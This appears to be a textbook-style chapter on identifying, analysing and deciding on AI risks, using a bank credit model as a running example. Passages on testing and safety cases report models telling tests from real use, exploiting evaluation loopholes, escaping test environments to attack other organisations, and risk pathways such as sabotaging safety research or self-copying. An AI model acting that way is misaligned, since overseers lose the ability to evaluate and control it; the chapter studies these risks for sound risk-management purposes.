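Interviews with experts and users can reveal local hazards. Crabtree and colleagues examined how people who build, attack and regulate AI systems recognise risk in their daily work, and whether general frameworks capture what they know. The study's title borrows the term "epistopics" from the sociologist Michael Lynch, who used it for standard topics of knowledge, such as observation and measurement, that people handle differently in practice from one setting to another. Crabtree and colleagues treat risk as an epistopic, and call the topics "iterable" because later studies elsewhere can extend them.

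The researchers spoke to five people for about five hours in total. Three worked for a medical device manufacturer, as its principal data scientist, a project manager and the director of research. The others were a security expert who worked on machine learning in vehicles and a policy expert who had worked for the UK's medical devices regulator. The researchers prepared no questions and recorded the conversations for analysis.

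The participants described risks in four places:

- **Development.** A new kind of device may have no predecessor to compare it with, so nobody has established how accurate it must be. The manufacturer then has to propose a standard and persuade the regulator.
- **Inside the machine.** AI components interact with others that different teams built separately. Encrypting a car's braking data protects privacy, for instance, but an attacker who removes the encryption key can disable the brakes.
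- **The setting of use.** The manufacturer's screening software performed differently depending on where in the English workflow it was placed. Some customers also disliked a version that passed 10% of images to a person, although fewer referrals would have meant more errors.
- **Regulation.** Many small updates can add up to a major change that no regulator has reviewed. Certifiers may also lack the expertise to examine the software's source code.

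Crabtree and colleagues say that, as far as they know, general frameworks contain none of these risks. That is probably too strong, because they did not compare their findings with the frameworks item by item, and they themselves cite provisions of the EU AI Act on foreseeable misuse and on the environment in which people use a system. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that frameworks name such risks in general terms and leave each organisation to discover how they arise.

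The study also used a small convenience sample of partners in a research project, and many other partners refused to speak on the record. Crabtree and colleagues reply that the risks come from how the work is organised and are not just personal opinions, so others in similar positions must face them too. This is a fair argument that the risks exist beyond these three organisations, but five interviews cannot show how common they are.

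For the bank, the study suggests asking loan officers what they do with a score. One branch might send every low-scoring application to a colleague for review while another refuses the applicant at once, so the same model would lead to different refusals. Interviews have limits here too, because officers never learn whether the people they turned away would have repaid, and rejected applicants may know of harms that nobody at the bank has seen.

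### Early-warning scans

Some hazards come from changes outside the organisation. IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) recommend regular scans for weak signals, meaning early and ambiguous signs that a new risk is forming or a familiar one is changing. They describe three situations to look for: a new technology whose effects nobody understands well, growing connections between systems, and a change in the conditions around an established product. The third might apply to the bank, since a recession could bring in applicants unlike the people in the model's training data.

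Most organisations revise their list of risks after an accident or near miss, or once a change has become obvious. IRGC wants them to look ahead for risks as well, and to appoint someone to coordinate this. Its cautionary example is Kodak, whose engineers developed digital photography in the 1970s. Film remained so profitable that managers held back from digital despite warnings from inside the company, and Kodak went bankrupt in 2012.

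The example relies on hindsight, since many weak signals come to nothing and a company that acted on all of them would waste a lot of money. A scan can justify a closer look, but it gives little information about probability. It also does not help if managers have reasons to ignore the results, as they did at Kodak.

### Tests and red-teaming

Testing provides more direct evidence. The bank can take past borrowers who repaid their loans, run their original applications through the model and count how many it would have refused. Suppose the model refuses 2% of creditworthy applicants in the larger group and 5% in the smaller one. The 5% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 10 errors in 200 cases.

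Such a test is informative only if its cases resemble those the model will be used on. The data scientist in the Crabtree study explained that test data should be independent of the training data. Even so, customers' images had dust and blur that the training images lacked. Similarly, the bank knows who repaid only among people who received a loan, so its test leaves out everyone its previous procedure rejected, including those it rejected by mistake.

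Developers of general-purpose models also run capability tests, which set tasks to find out what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. A model that succeeds at a task has the capability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or given the model too few tools. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. They also find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities may go undetected before release.

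Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Because red teams look for unusual conditions, they can find hazards that ordinary tests miss. The security expert in the Crabtree study said that flashing headlights at a car's sensors could be enough to trigger its emergency brakes. A red team at the bank might submit pairs of applications that differ only in a detail associated with the smaller group, such as a postcode. If the scores differ, the team has found a weakness but does not know how many real applicants it affects. Matching scores do not rule out weaknesses that another team might find.

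Testing can cause harm. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models reached other organisations' real systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The inventory should therefore include systems under test as well as those in use. Lau and colleagues also describe two new California laws that create procedures for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. These may help buyers judge who is competent to test a system, though a certified evaluator's results can still be hard to interpret.

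### Suppliers' documents

A deployer that buys a model usually depends on the supplier for information about training data, test results and known weaknesses. The supplier's documents can show what was tested and for which uses, but they rarely show how the model will perform on the deployer's own customers. A supplier that wants to make a sale also has little reason to emphasise the model's failures. A bank buying a model, for example, should ask how many people from smaller customer groups were in the training data, and repeat the most important tests itself. If the supplier refuses to answer, the bank should record the refusal in its risk register.

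In the EU, companies that build products on another company's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office, which supervises such models. They must identify themselves when they use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, which may discourage a small company that cannot easily change supplier.

Governments also depend on developers for much of their information. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. California's SB 53 reduces the state's lack of information by requiring large frontier developers to send it quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. But the companies write the summaries, and the state has limited ability to find out what they omit.

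### Staff who report concerns

Employees can supply risk information that official documents leave out. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two people who emailed OpenAI's top executives about weak security around model tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Because the warning had already reached top executives, a better reporting channel would not have been enough.

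Other employees keep quiet because they could lose their jobs or shares. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it generally protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers AI staff worry about are not illegal.

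SB 53 partly addresses this problem in California. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, any employee of a frontier developer can tell the authorities about a breach of the law, including a failure to follow the company's own safety framework. Employees whose job involves serious safety incidents may also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on the response and inform the board every quarter.

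The whistleblower protections in California's new AI safety law have considerable gaps. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although developers rely on both for safety tests. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, but the employee can also sue for damages. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticises late amendments that weakened the bill.

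A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still before Congress in August 2026. It would cover contractors and former employees and stop companies from using confidentiality agreements against protected reports. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026) support the bill but note that it omits outside evaluators and breaches of state law. They also object that its wording on reports of danger might require employees to prove that the company failed to respond appropriately.

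The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from people with a professional connection to the providers that the AI Office supervises. According to the legal journal eucrim, the office normally gives feedback within three months, and EU protection against retaliation has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026. The bank's staff gain little from this yet, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 and August 2028. They would have to rely on older laws, including consumer protection and privacy laws.

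There is little public evidence on how often staff use the official channels. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes how the state's attorney general invited AI workers in September 2026 to report unsafe practices, anonymously if they wished, but the invitation does not show whether anyone responded. The best-known warnings became public in other ways. For example, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on social media the same month and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives.

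A month later, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that three people believed OpenAI had dismissed them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but either way the dispute may deter other employees from speaking out.

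### The bank's register entry

The bank can now combine its findings. An entry at this stage should separate what the bank has observed from what it suspects, and assign each gap to someone who can close it.

| Field | Entry before launch |
|---|---|
| Risk | The model refuses creditworthy applicants in the smaller group more often than those in the larger group |
| System and use | Credit model from an outside supplier; consumer loans only; 10,000 applications a month |
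| Hazard | The model scores some creditworthy people too low. Suspected cause: too few people from the smaller group in the training data |
| People exposed | About 8,000 creditworthy applicants a month, 1,000 of them in the smaller group |
| Evidence | Test on past borrowers who repaid: 2% wrongly refused in the larger group, 5% in the smaller group (10 of 200) |
| Gap: small sample | The risk team will look for more test cases from the smaller group |
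| Gap: training data | The purchasing manager will ask the supplier how many people from each group it included |
| Gap: daily use | The risk team will ask each branch how it handles low scores |
| Gap: past refusals | No repayment data exist for people whom the bank turned away; the risk team will propose a way to study them |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Measures | None yet |
| Status | Open; the risk committee will not consider the launch until the risk team has estimated the size of the risk |

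The first three gaps can be closed with time and cooperation alone, but the fourth is more expensive to close. The bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans and leave some borrowers with debts they cannot afford. If the head of lending decides against the experiment, the bank should record that decision in the register and keep the gap open, so that nobody later mistakes the 5% for an error rate among all creditworthy applicants in the smaller group.

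## Analysing risk: from evidence to an estimate

The bank's register now contains evidence that the credit model treats two groups unequally, but not yet an estimate of the harm. The task of risk analysis is to produce one. Much of the field still starts from three questions that Kaplan and Garrick (1981) posed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*: What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences?

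### Scenarios, probabilities and expected loss

An analyst answers these questions by listing scenarios and giving each one a probability and a measure of damage. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole list. Suppose the bank's risk team thinks of three things that could go badly wrong in the model's first year, besides its routine errors, and assumes that no two will happen together. The figures are invented.

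| Scenario | Probability | Extra wrongful refusals | Probability of at least this many | Probability × refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payslip reader misreads a new format | 10% | 100 | 15% | 10 |
| A recession brings in unfamiliar applicants | 4% | 500 | 5% | 20 |
| A faulty update goes unnoticed for months | 1% | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |

The total of the last column is the expected loss. If p is the probability of a scenario and x its damage, then:

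Expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ = 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 refusals

Expected loss is the average loss a bank would have if it could repeat the same year many times. It lets managers compare different risks on one scale, and it works well for an insurer with thousands of small, similar losses. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives it as a common definition of risk.

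Kaplan and Garrick find that definition misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. The bank's table shows an 85% chance of no extra refusals and a 1% chance of 4,000, but no scenario produces 70. The faulty update would overwhelm a complaints team staffed for 70 cases. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to show decision-makers a risk curve, which plots each level of damage against the probability of reaching or exceeding it, as in the table's fourth column. When the probabilities are uncertain, they recommend a family of curves. They also keep different kinds of damage, such as deaths and lost property, on separate axes.

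The list of scenarios is never complete. A critic of the Reactor Safety Study, which analysed accidents at nuclear power plants, could object that the real danger lay in scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agree, but reply that the same is true of every alternative to building reactors. They suggest adding a row for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including the fact that no such scenario has happened yet.

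For a new AI system, that fact is weak evidence. Even if the bank's model ran for 12 months without a surprise, the chance of one could still be as high as 22% a month, because at that rate about 5% of 12-month runs would have no surprises. Before launch, the bank has no operating record for the model.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a frequency, the result of repeated trials, from a probability, a degree of belief. The 5% error rate in the bank's test is a frequency, while the 1% for a faulty update is a probability because the bank has never seen such an update. They use a lottery to give these beliefs a common meaning. Someone who assigns 1% to an event should be as confident of it as of drawing one particular coupon from a basket of 100. They think people with too little data have to use probabilities.

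Two people can still give the same probability for very different reasons. An engineer who has studied the supplier's past updates and a manager who is guessing might both estimate 1%. Aven (2010) therefore includes the background knowledge and assumptions behind a probability in the description of the risk.

### The bank's routine errors

The bank has test data on the model's routine errors, so they are easier to estimate. Applying the test's error rates of 2% and 5% to the creditworthy applicants in the two groups gives:

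7,000 × 2% + 1,000 × 5% = 140 + 50 = 190 wrongful refusals a month

The total no longer shows the inequality that prompted the inquiry. A model that refused 2.375% of creditworthy people in both groups would also produce 190 wrongful refusals, about 166 in the larger group and 24 in the smaller. The total also counts every refusal equally, although some applicants will find another lender within a day and others will find none.

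The estimate of 50 is imprecise because it comes from only 10 errors in 200 cases. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2.4% to 9%, so the model might wrongly refuse between 24 and 90 people a month in the smaller group. If the 2% rate for the larger group is accurate, the total is between 164 and 230.

If the smaller group were also wrongly refused at a rate of 2%, it would have 20 wrongful refusals a month. The interval starts just above 2%, so the gap is probably real, but it could account for as few as 4 additional refusals a month or as many as 70. The bank would need about 1,800 test cases from the smaller group to narrow the range to roughly 4% to 6%.

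The interval accounts for random variation in which borrowers were tested, but not for the missing data on people the bank turned away, so the true rate could lie outside it. More cases of the same kind would not fill this gap. Whether the bank can accept 190 wrongful refusals depends on the risk tolerance it has set.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations skip these calculations and use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a label or colour that indicates how urgent a risk is. IRGC illustrates its evaluation step with such a grid, which runs from "improbable" to "most likely" and from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The simplest version has four cells:

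| | Loss up to €1 million | Loss above €1 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability above 10%** | Medium | High |
| **Probability up to 10%** | Low | Medium |

An 11% chance of losing €1.1 million falls in the "high" cell, with an expected loss of €121,000. A 9% chance of losing €9 million falls in the "medium" cell, although its expected loss is €810,000. A manager who dealt with "high" risks first would start with the one whose expected loss is about a seventh of the other's.

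Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of risk matrices and found that such errors are hard to avoid. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks can receive the same rating because they fall within the same wide bands.

A risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than picking at random if the more severe risks are also the less frequent ones. This pattern is realistic, since organisations work hardest to make their most serious accidents rare. Suppose a matrix divides probability at 50% and loss at €5 million. A 70% chance of losing €0.5 million and a 5% chance of losing €7 million both count as "medium", and each has an expected loss of €350,000. A 40% chance of losing €3.5 million counts as "low", although its expected loss is €1.4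 million, four times as large.

Cox adds that the ratings are a poor guide to spending on safeguards. He also notes that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because each must judge which band an uncertain consequence belongs in. Numbering the bands from 1 to 5 does not help, since the numbers show only the order. A severity of 4 might be twice as bad as a 3, or a hundred times as bad. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such scales with measured quantities and probability distributions.

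Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices on the grounds that they keep a risk workshop on track, make priorities somewhat more consistent and present complex data concisely. The discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot agrees with much of what Cox found but objects that studying a matrix apart from the information people put into it is like judging a drug by a laboratory test alone. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, concedes that matrices are intuitive and easy to use.

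Cox notes that little rigorous research has tested whether matrices improve decisions, so Talbot's defence of them is also unproven. A matrix seems reasonable for sorting a long list of minor risks if the register keeps the underlying figures. It works badly for the bank's unequal refusals, because some wrongful refusals are practically certain and the probability band therefore adds almost no information. The committee needs to know how many wrongful refusals there will be and in which group.

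### Matching the analysis to the state of knowledge

IRGC's division of risks into simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous also helps analysts choose a method. IRGC considers car accidents a relatively simple risk. Their causes are familiar, so analysts can rely on existing routines and statistics. The bank's payslip reader may be similar. Staff can check a few hundred readings against the original payslips, count the errors and expect a similar rate as long as the formats don't change.

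Complex risks require models and experiments. IRGC gives the example of infrastructure, where hospitals depend on the power network and the power network on fuel, so a failure in one can spread to the others. The bank's gap in refusals is also complex. The risk team could rerun the model without applicants' postcodes and find the gap unchanged, because income and employment history carry much of the same information about group membership. The team would have to test combinations of variables and would probably need outside statisticians.

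When a risk is uncertain, analysts can state how confident they are, calculate the result under several assumptions and examine whether people could recover from the harm. A more elaborate model of the same poor data does not help. The bank, for example, is missing data on past refusals, so its estimate of wrongful refusals is uncertain. If the true error rate among all creditworthy applicants in the smaller group were 10%, the model would wrongly refuse 100 of them a month instead of 50. A range of 50 to 100 is more useful to the risk committee than a single figure based on an unchecked assumption.

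Measurement cannot settle an ambiguous risk. IRGC describes the European dispute over genetically modified crops, in which the public distrusted the evidence that companies produced to register their products. A 2015 directive allowed member states to restrict or ban crops that had EU authorisation. In such disputes, an analyst can separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values and report the results under each side's definition. The bank, for example, could compare how often it refuses creditworthy people in each group, or check whether people with the same score repay equally often in both. A model may do well on one measure and badly on the other, and the data do not show which is fairer.

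Many AI risks combine several of these features, and the mix changes as people gain experience. The label also affects who takes part, so a company that wants to keep outsiders away has a reason to call its risk simple. The register should therefore record the reasons for the label.

### Estimating harms without a track record

The most severe risks from general-purpose AI have few or no past cases to count, so analysts break the path to harm into steps and estimate each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls such a path a risk scenario, a sequence of causes that links a hazard to a harm. It draws on two engineering techniques: fault trees, which work back from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and event trees, which branch forward from an initial event according to what works or fails next.

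*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports a simple formula for such a scenario:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 10% and 4% gives 0.2%. Each probability must be conditional on the previous steps having happened. Errors also multiply, so if all three values were half of what they should be, the result would be one eighth of the correct figure.

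Larger risk models use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that influence it. Analysts can enter ranges instead of single values, draw many random samples from them and see which step contributes most to the uncertainty. When new evidence arrives, they can revise one part of the network without rebuilding the rest.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. The researchers first estimated the risk in each scenario without AI. They then used models' scores on cybersecurity tests as key risk indicators (measurable signs of how large a risk is) and estimated how attackers' prospects would change at different scores. The network combines these figures to estimate the proportionate increase in expected harm. They also had language models supply some of the estimates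 and compared them with human estimates.

The hardest step is estimating from a model's test score what people could do with the model in the real world. Few data exist on this, so researchers usually ask experts, a method known as expert elicitation. *The Role of Risk Modeling* describes a 2025 study by Murray in which cybersecurity experts saw increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. For each level of difficulty, they estimated the probability that attackers with access to such a model would complete a given step of an attack. Murray used the IDEA protocol, in which experts answer alone, compare and discuss their answers, and then revise them in private before the organisers combine the results. The discussion can expose misunderstandings, and the private answers reduce the influence of the loudest or most senior person.

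The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) used elicitation on a larger scale, asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for what the probability would be if language models had reached certain capabilities. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% initially and at 1.5% if models had several of these capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Because each such epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, that increase amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

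*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by Righetti, combines historical cases, expert judgement and the record of comparable events in a simple model. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps with planning an attack. Under these assumptions, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which Righetti equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

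The two studies address different questions, so their probabilities are not directly comparable, but the estimates of harm depend heavily on the assumed severity. Righetti's figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, whereas the calculation of 1,200 deaths uses the minimum of 100,000. The conversion into money implies a value of roughly $8 million per life, which is a judgement that biological evidence cannot settle.

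Agreement between medians is also only limited reassurance. A reader who sees only the Institute's median of 1.5% cannot tell how far apart its experts' answers were. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, reviewed Righetti's report. Their medians were close to the report's estimates, but *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that every forecast had high uncertainty. The range of answers and the reasons behind the extreme ones may matter more than the median when deciding on safeguards.

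Researchers have checked some of these judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial in which people attempted laboratory tasks with or without a language model. The median forecaster expected 12% of those with only the internet to succeed at three core tasks, but 7% did. The median forecast for those with language models in mid-2025 was 27%, but 5% succeeded. Superforecasters came closer than the biosecurity and virology experts.

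After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They had reason to be cautious, because the trial measured only one part of the path to harm and today's AI models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. The result is better evidence that experts can misjudge how an AI model affects novices than that the danger is small. Quantitative risk models are therefore most useful for comparing scenarios and finding the assumptions that matter most. A figure such as 1.5% is less reliable than an accident rate based on decades of records.

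### Structured arguments instead of a number

A developer that decides it cannot defend any single probability can instead write a structured argument, also called a safety case, which breaks the conclusion that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used such arguments. Anthropic publishes them in its risk reports, including its *Risk Report* (2026) from February and a longer one from August.

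The August report considers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains the argument about misalignment, which is the most formal of the three. The argument covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The report defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. This definition excludes harm from honest mistakes and careless code.

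Anthropic lists eight pathways by which such harm might occur, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself to outside computers. It then divides the risk into misalignment that arises naturally and acts through a listed pathway, misalignment that arises naturally but acts in another way, and misalignment that somebody has deliberately created. It divides the first category again by whether it has reason to think the misalignment exists, and by whether the misalignment would be "pervasive", affecting a broad range of inputs, or "context-dependent", appearing only under particular conditions, which tests might miss.

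The risk from each type of misalignment is its probability, multiplied by the expected harm if it occurs and by the share of that harm that remains after safeguards. In the argument, most of these factors have a verbal rating.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share remaining after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
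| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (Claim 4) | Low in combination with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

The argument's three remaining claims are that the models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without anyone noticing (Claim 1), that the eight pathways cover the threats well enough (Claim 7), and that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low (Claim 8). Anthropic derives a "very low" risk from the claims about the listed pathways, then raises it to "low" to allow for uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the overall rating was "very low" in the company's previous report and that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change.

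The argument has the same form as an expected loss calculation, but with words in place of numbers. This avoids false precision but makes the result harder to use, because two readers may understand "low" very differently, and neither can check the conclusion by multiplying the estimates. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) contrasts quantitative methods, which can describe a risk by a probability distribution over its outcomes, with qualitative ones, which produce adjectives such as "small".

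Claim 7 serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios, and it faces the same difficulty. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the support for the claim amounts to Anthropic having tried its best to think of pathways. Careful thought is some evidence that the list of pathways is complete, but this evidence is weakest for new systems whose behaviour has already surprised their developers.

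Structured arguments also fail when several claims depend on one assumption. In many of its claims, Anthropic infers that a problem is unlikely because nobody has observed it. This inference works only if the problem would have been visible, which Claim 1 asserts. Anthropic acknowledges that many other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Critics dispute whether the company's monitoring is good enough to support Claim 1.

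An invented example shows why a shared assumption matters. Suppose that, if models cannot conceal a certain kind of problem, it has a 1% chance of existing and, if it exists, a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. The combined risk is 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the models can conceal such problems, which would raise the two figures to 20% and 90%. The combined risk becomes 95% × 0.1% + 5% × 18%, or about 1%. This is about ten times higher, and nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is wrong. A reviewer who examined each claim separately could miss this.

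An argument that depends on a long chain of claims is fragile even if the claims share no assumption. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are true. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic report, observes that people often draft safety cases as strict logical proofs, although the evidence is fuzzy and has to be weighed. It praises Anthropic for indicating roughly how strong each piece of evidence was.

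A carefully structured argument can still fail to support its conclusion. Anthropic's February report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

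## Deciding what to do about a risk

The bank's risk team estimates that the model would wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants in the smaller group, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%. Whether the bank should launch the model also depends on how much harm people are willing to tolerate and how far the bank can reduce it.

### Acceptable, tolerable and intolerable risks

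IRGC calls a risk acceptable if nobody needs to reduce it, tolerable if its benefits justify taking it provided that someone reduces it, and intolerable if no safeguard could make it worth taking. People should give up an activity that carries an intolerable risk or find a substitute.

People can agree on the size of a risk and still classify it differently. Most experts think serious nuclear accidents are unlikely but could be devastating. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, many countries suspended or phased out nuclear power, while others kept building plants to meet energy demand and cut emissions.

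IRGC's example of an acceptable risk is less convincing. People who buy internet-connected devices put up with threats to their security and privacy for convenience, and IRGC concludes that they find these risks acceptable. But buyers may not know how easily someone could hack the device, and a hacked device can be used to attack people who never bought one. Similarly, people who apply for a bank loan have not agreed to the error rate of the bank's model.

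Once managers know that a risk needs attention, they can avoid, reduce, transfer or accept it:

- **Avoid.** The bank could drop the model and keep its present procedure. That procedure also makes mistakes, and if it wrongly refuses more than 5% of the smaller group, dropping the model would leave those applicants worse off.
- **Reduce.** The bank could retrain the model or have loan officers review its refusals.
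- **Transfer.** Insurance or a contract with the supplier could cover the bank's losses from lawsuits. The rejected applicants would still not get their loans.
- **Accept.** The bank could launch the model and live with the errors that remain, ideally with its reasons in the risk register.

Most decisions combine these options. If the bank reviews refusals, for example, it still has to accept the mistakes that its loan officers miss.

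### Should the people who assess a risk also decide?

IRGC separates assessing a risk from managing it so that both tasks are more objective and the people doing them are easier to hold to account. If the bank's launch went badly, an outsider could tell whether the risk team had underestimated the errors or the committee had knowingly accepted too many. The separation would also keep the committee from presenting its choice as a technical finding and the risk team from adjusting its estimate to steer the decision.

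The main objection is that an assessment already contains value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept one have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

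Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability and leave others to decide whether to act on it. The bank's risk team can follow this advice by reporting a range of error rates without calling the model safe. But the team has still chosen which groups to compare and counted every wrongful refusal equally.

Separating risk assessment from risk management cannot make the estimate free of values, so the risk team should tell the committee which of the team's assumptions could change the decision. The committee can then choose between them openly. In 1983 the US National Research Council advised regulators to distinguish clearly between assessing and managing risks, but not to move the two tasks into separate organisations.

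### From risk tolerance to measurable thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* describes how a developer can turn a judgement about tolerable risk into a rule that staff can apply. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a limit on the probability of a given amount of damage in a given period. If the damage is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario in words and limit its probability. One of the paper's examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

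Nobody can observe such a probability directly, so the developer uses a risk model to translate it into measurable indicators. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, shows how large the risk is. A key control indicator, such as how often users get past the safeguards, shows how well the protection works. Each has a threshold, and if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own.

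In a fictional example from the paper, a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The developer must then meet a specified level of security against theft of the model, which keeps the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on one another, so choosing any two determines the third. A developer with better safeguards could in principle build a more capable model at the same level of risk, but few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so developers mainly have to limit capabilities. If the safeguards fall short, the developer has to pause development until they improve.

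Past a certain level of capability, the paper also expects developers to provide positive evidence that a model will not cause harm, because tests can no longer show that it is unable to. In early 2025, no method offered a strong guarantee of this for large language models.

The paper recommends setting the tolerance and thresholds before the final training run. Safeguards such as strong protection against theft take a long time to build, and a finished model creates commercial pressure to release it. Developers can use the performance of smaller models to predict which thresholds the larger model will cross, then check the predictions during training.

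These decisions all depend on the risk model that links test scores to real harm. If that model is wrong, a developer could meet every threshold and still exceed its risk tolerance.

### The bank's decision

For the bank, the calculation is simple. Its risk committee sets a tolerance of 3% wrongful refusals in any group. The risk indicator is the share of creditworthy applicants in each group whom the model refuses, and the control indicator is the share of those refusals that loan officers reverse on review. The residual risk is then:

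Remaining wrongful refusals = model's rate × (1 − share reversed)

The larger group's rate of 2% is within the tolerance without a review, but the smaller group's 5% exceeds it, so the bank needs a safeguard. In a trial, loan officers who reviewed the model's decisions reversed 60% of the wrongful refusals.

| Model's rate in the smaller group | Rate after review | Within 3%? | Share of refusals officers must reverse |
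|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (lower limit) | 1.0% | Yes | None |
| 5% (best estimate) | 2.0% | Yes | 40% |
| 7.5% | 3.0% | Just | 60% |
| 9% (upper limit) | 3.6% | No | 67% |

The model passes if the rule uses the best estimate and fails if it uses the upper limit. The bank would wrongly refuse 20 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants a month in the smaller group if the best estimate is right, and 36 if the upper limit is.

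Using the best estimate makes sense when overestimating and underestimating the risk would do about equal harm. A bank that always assumed the worst would reject many useful models, including some that treat applicants better than its present procedure does. In this case, though, the harms are unequal. If the estimate is too low, the harm falls on the applicants, who had no part in the decision.

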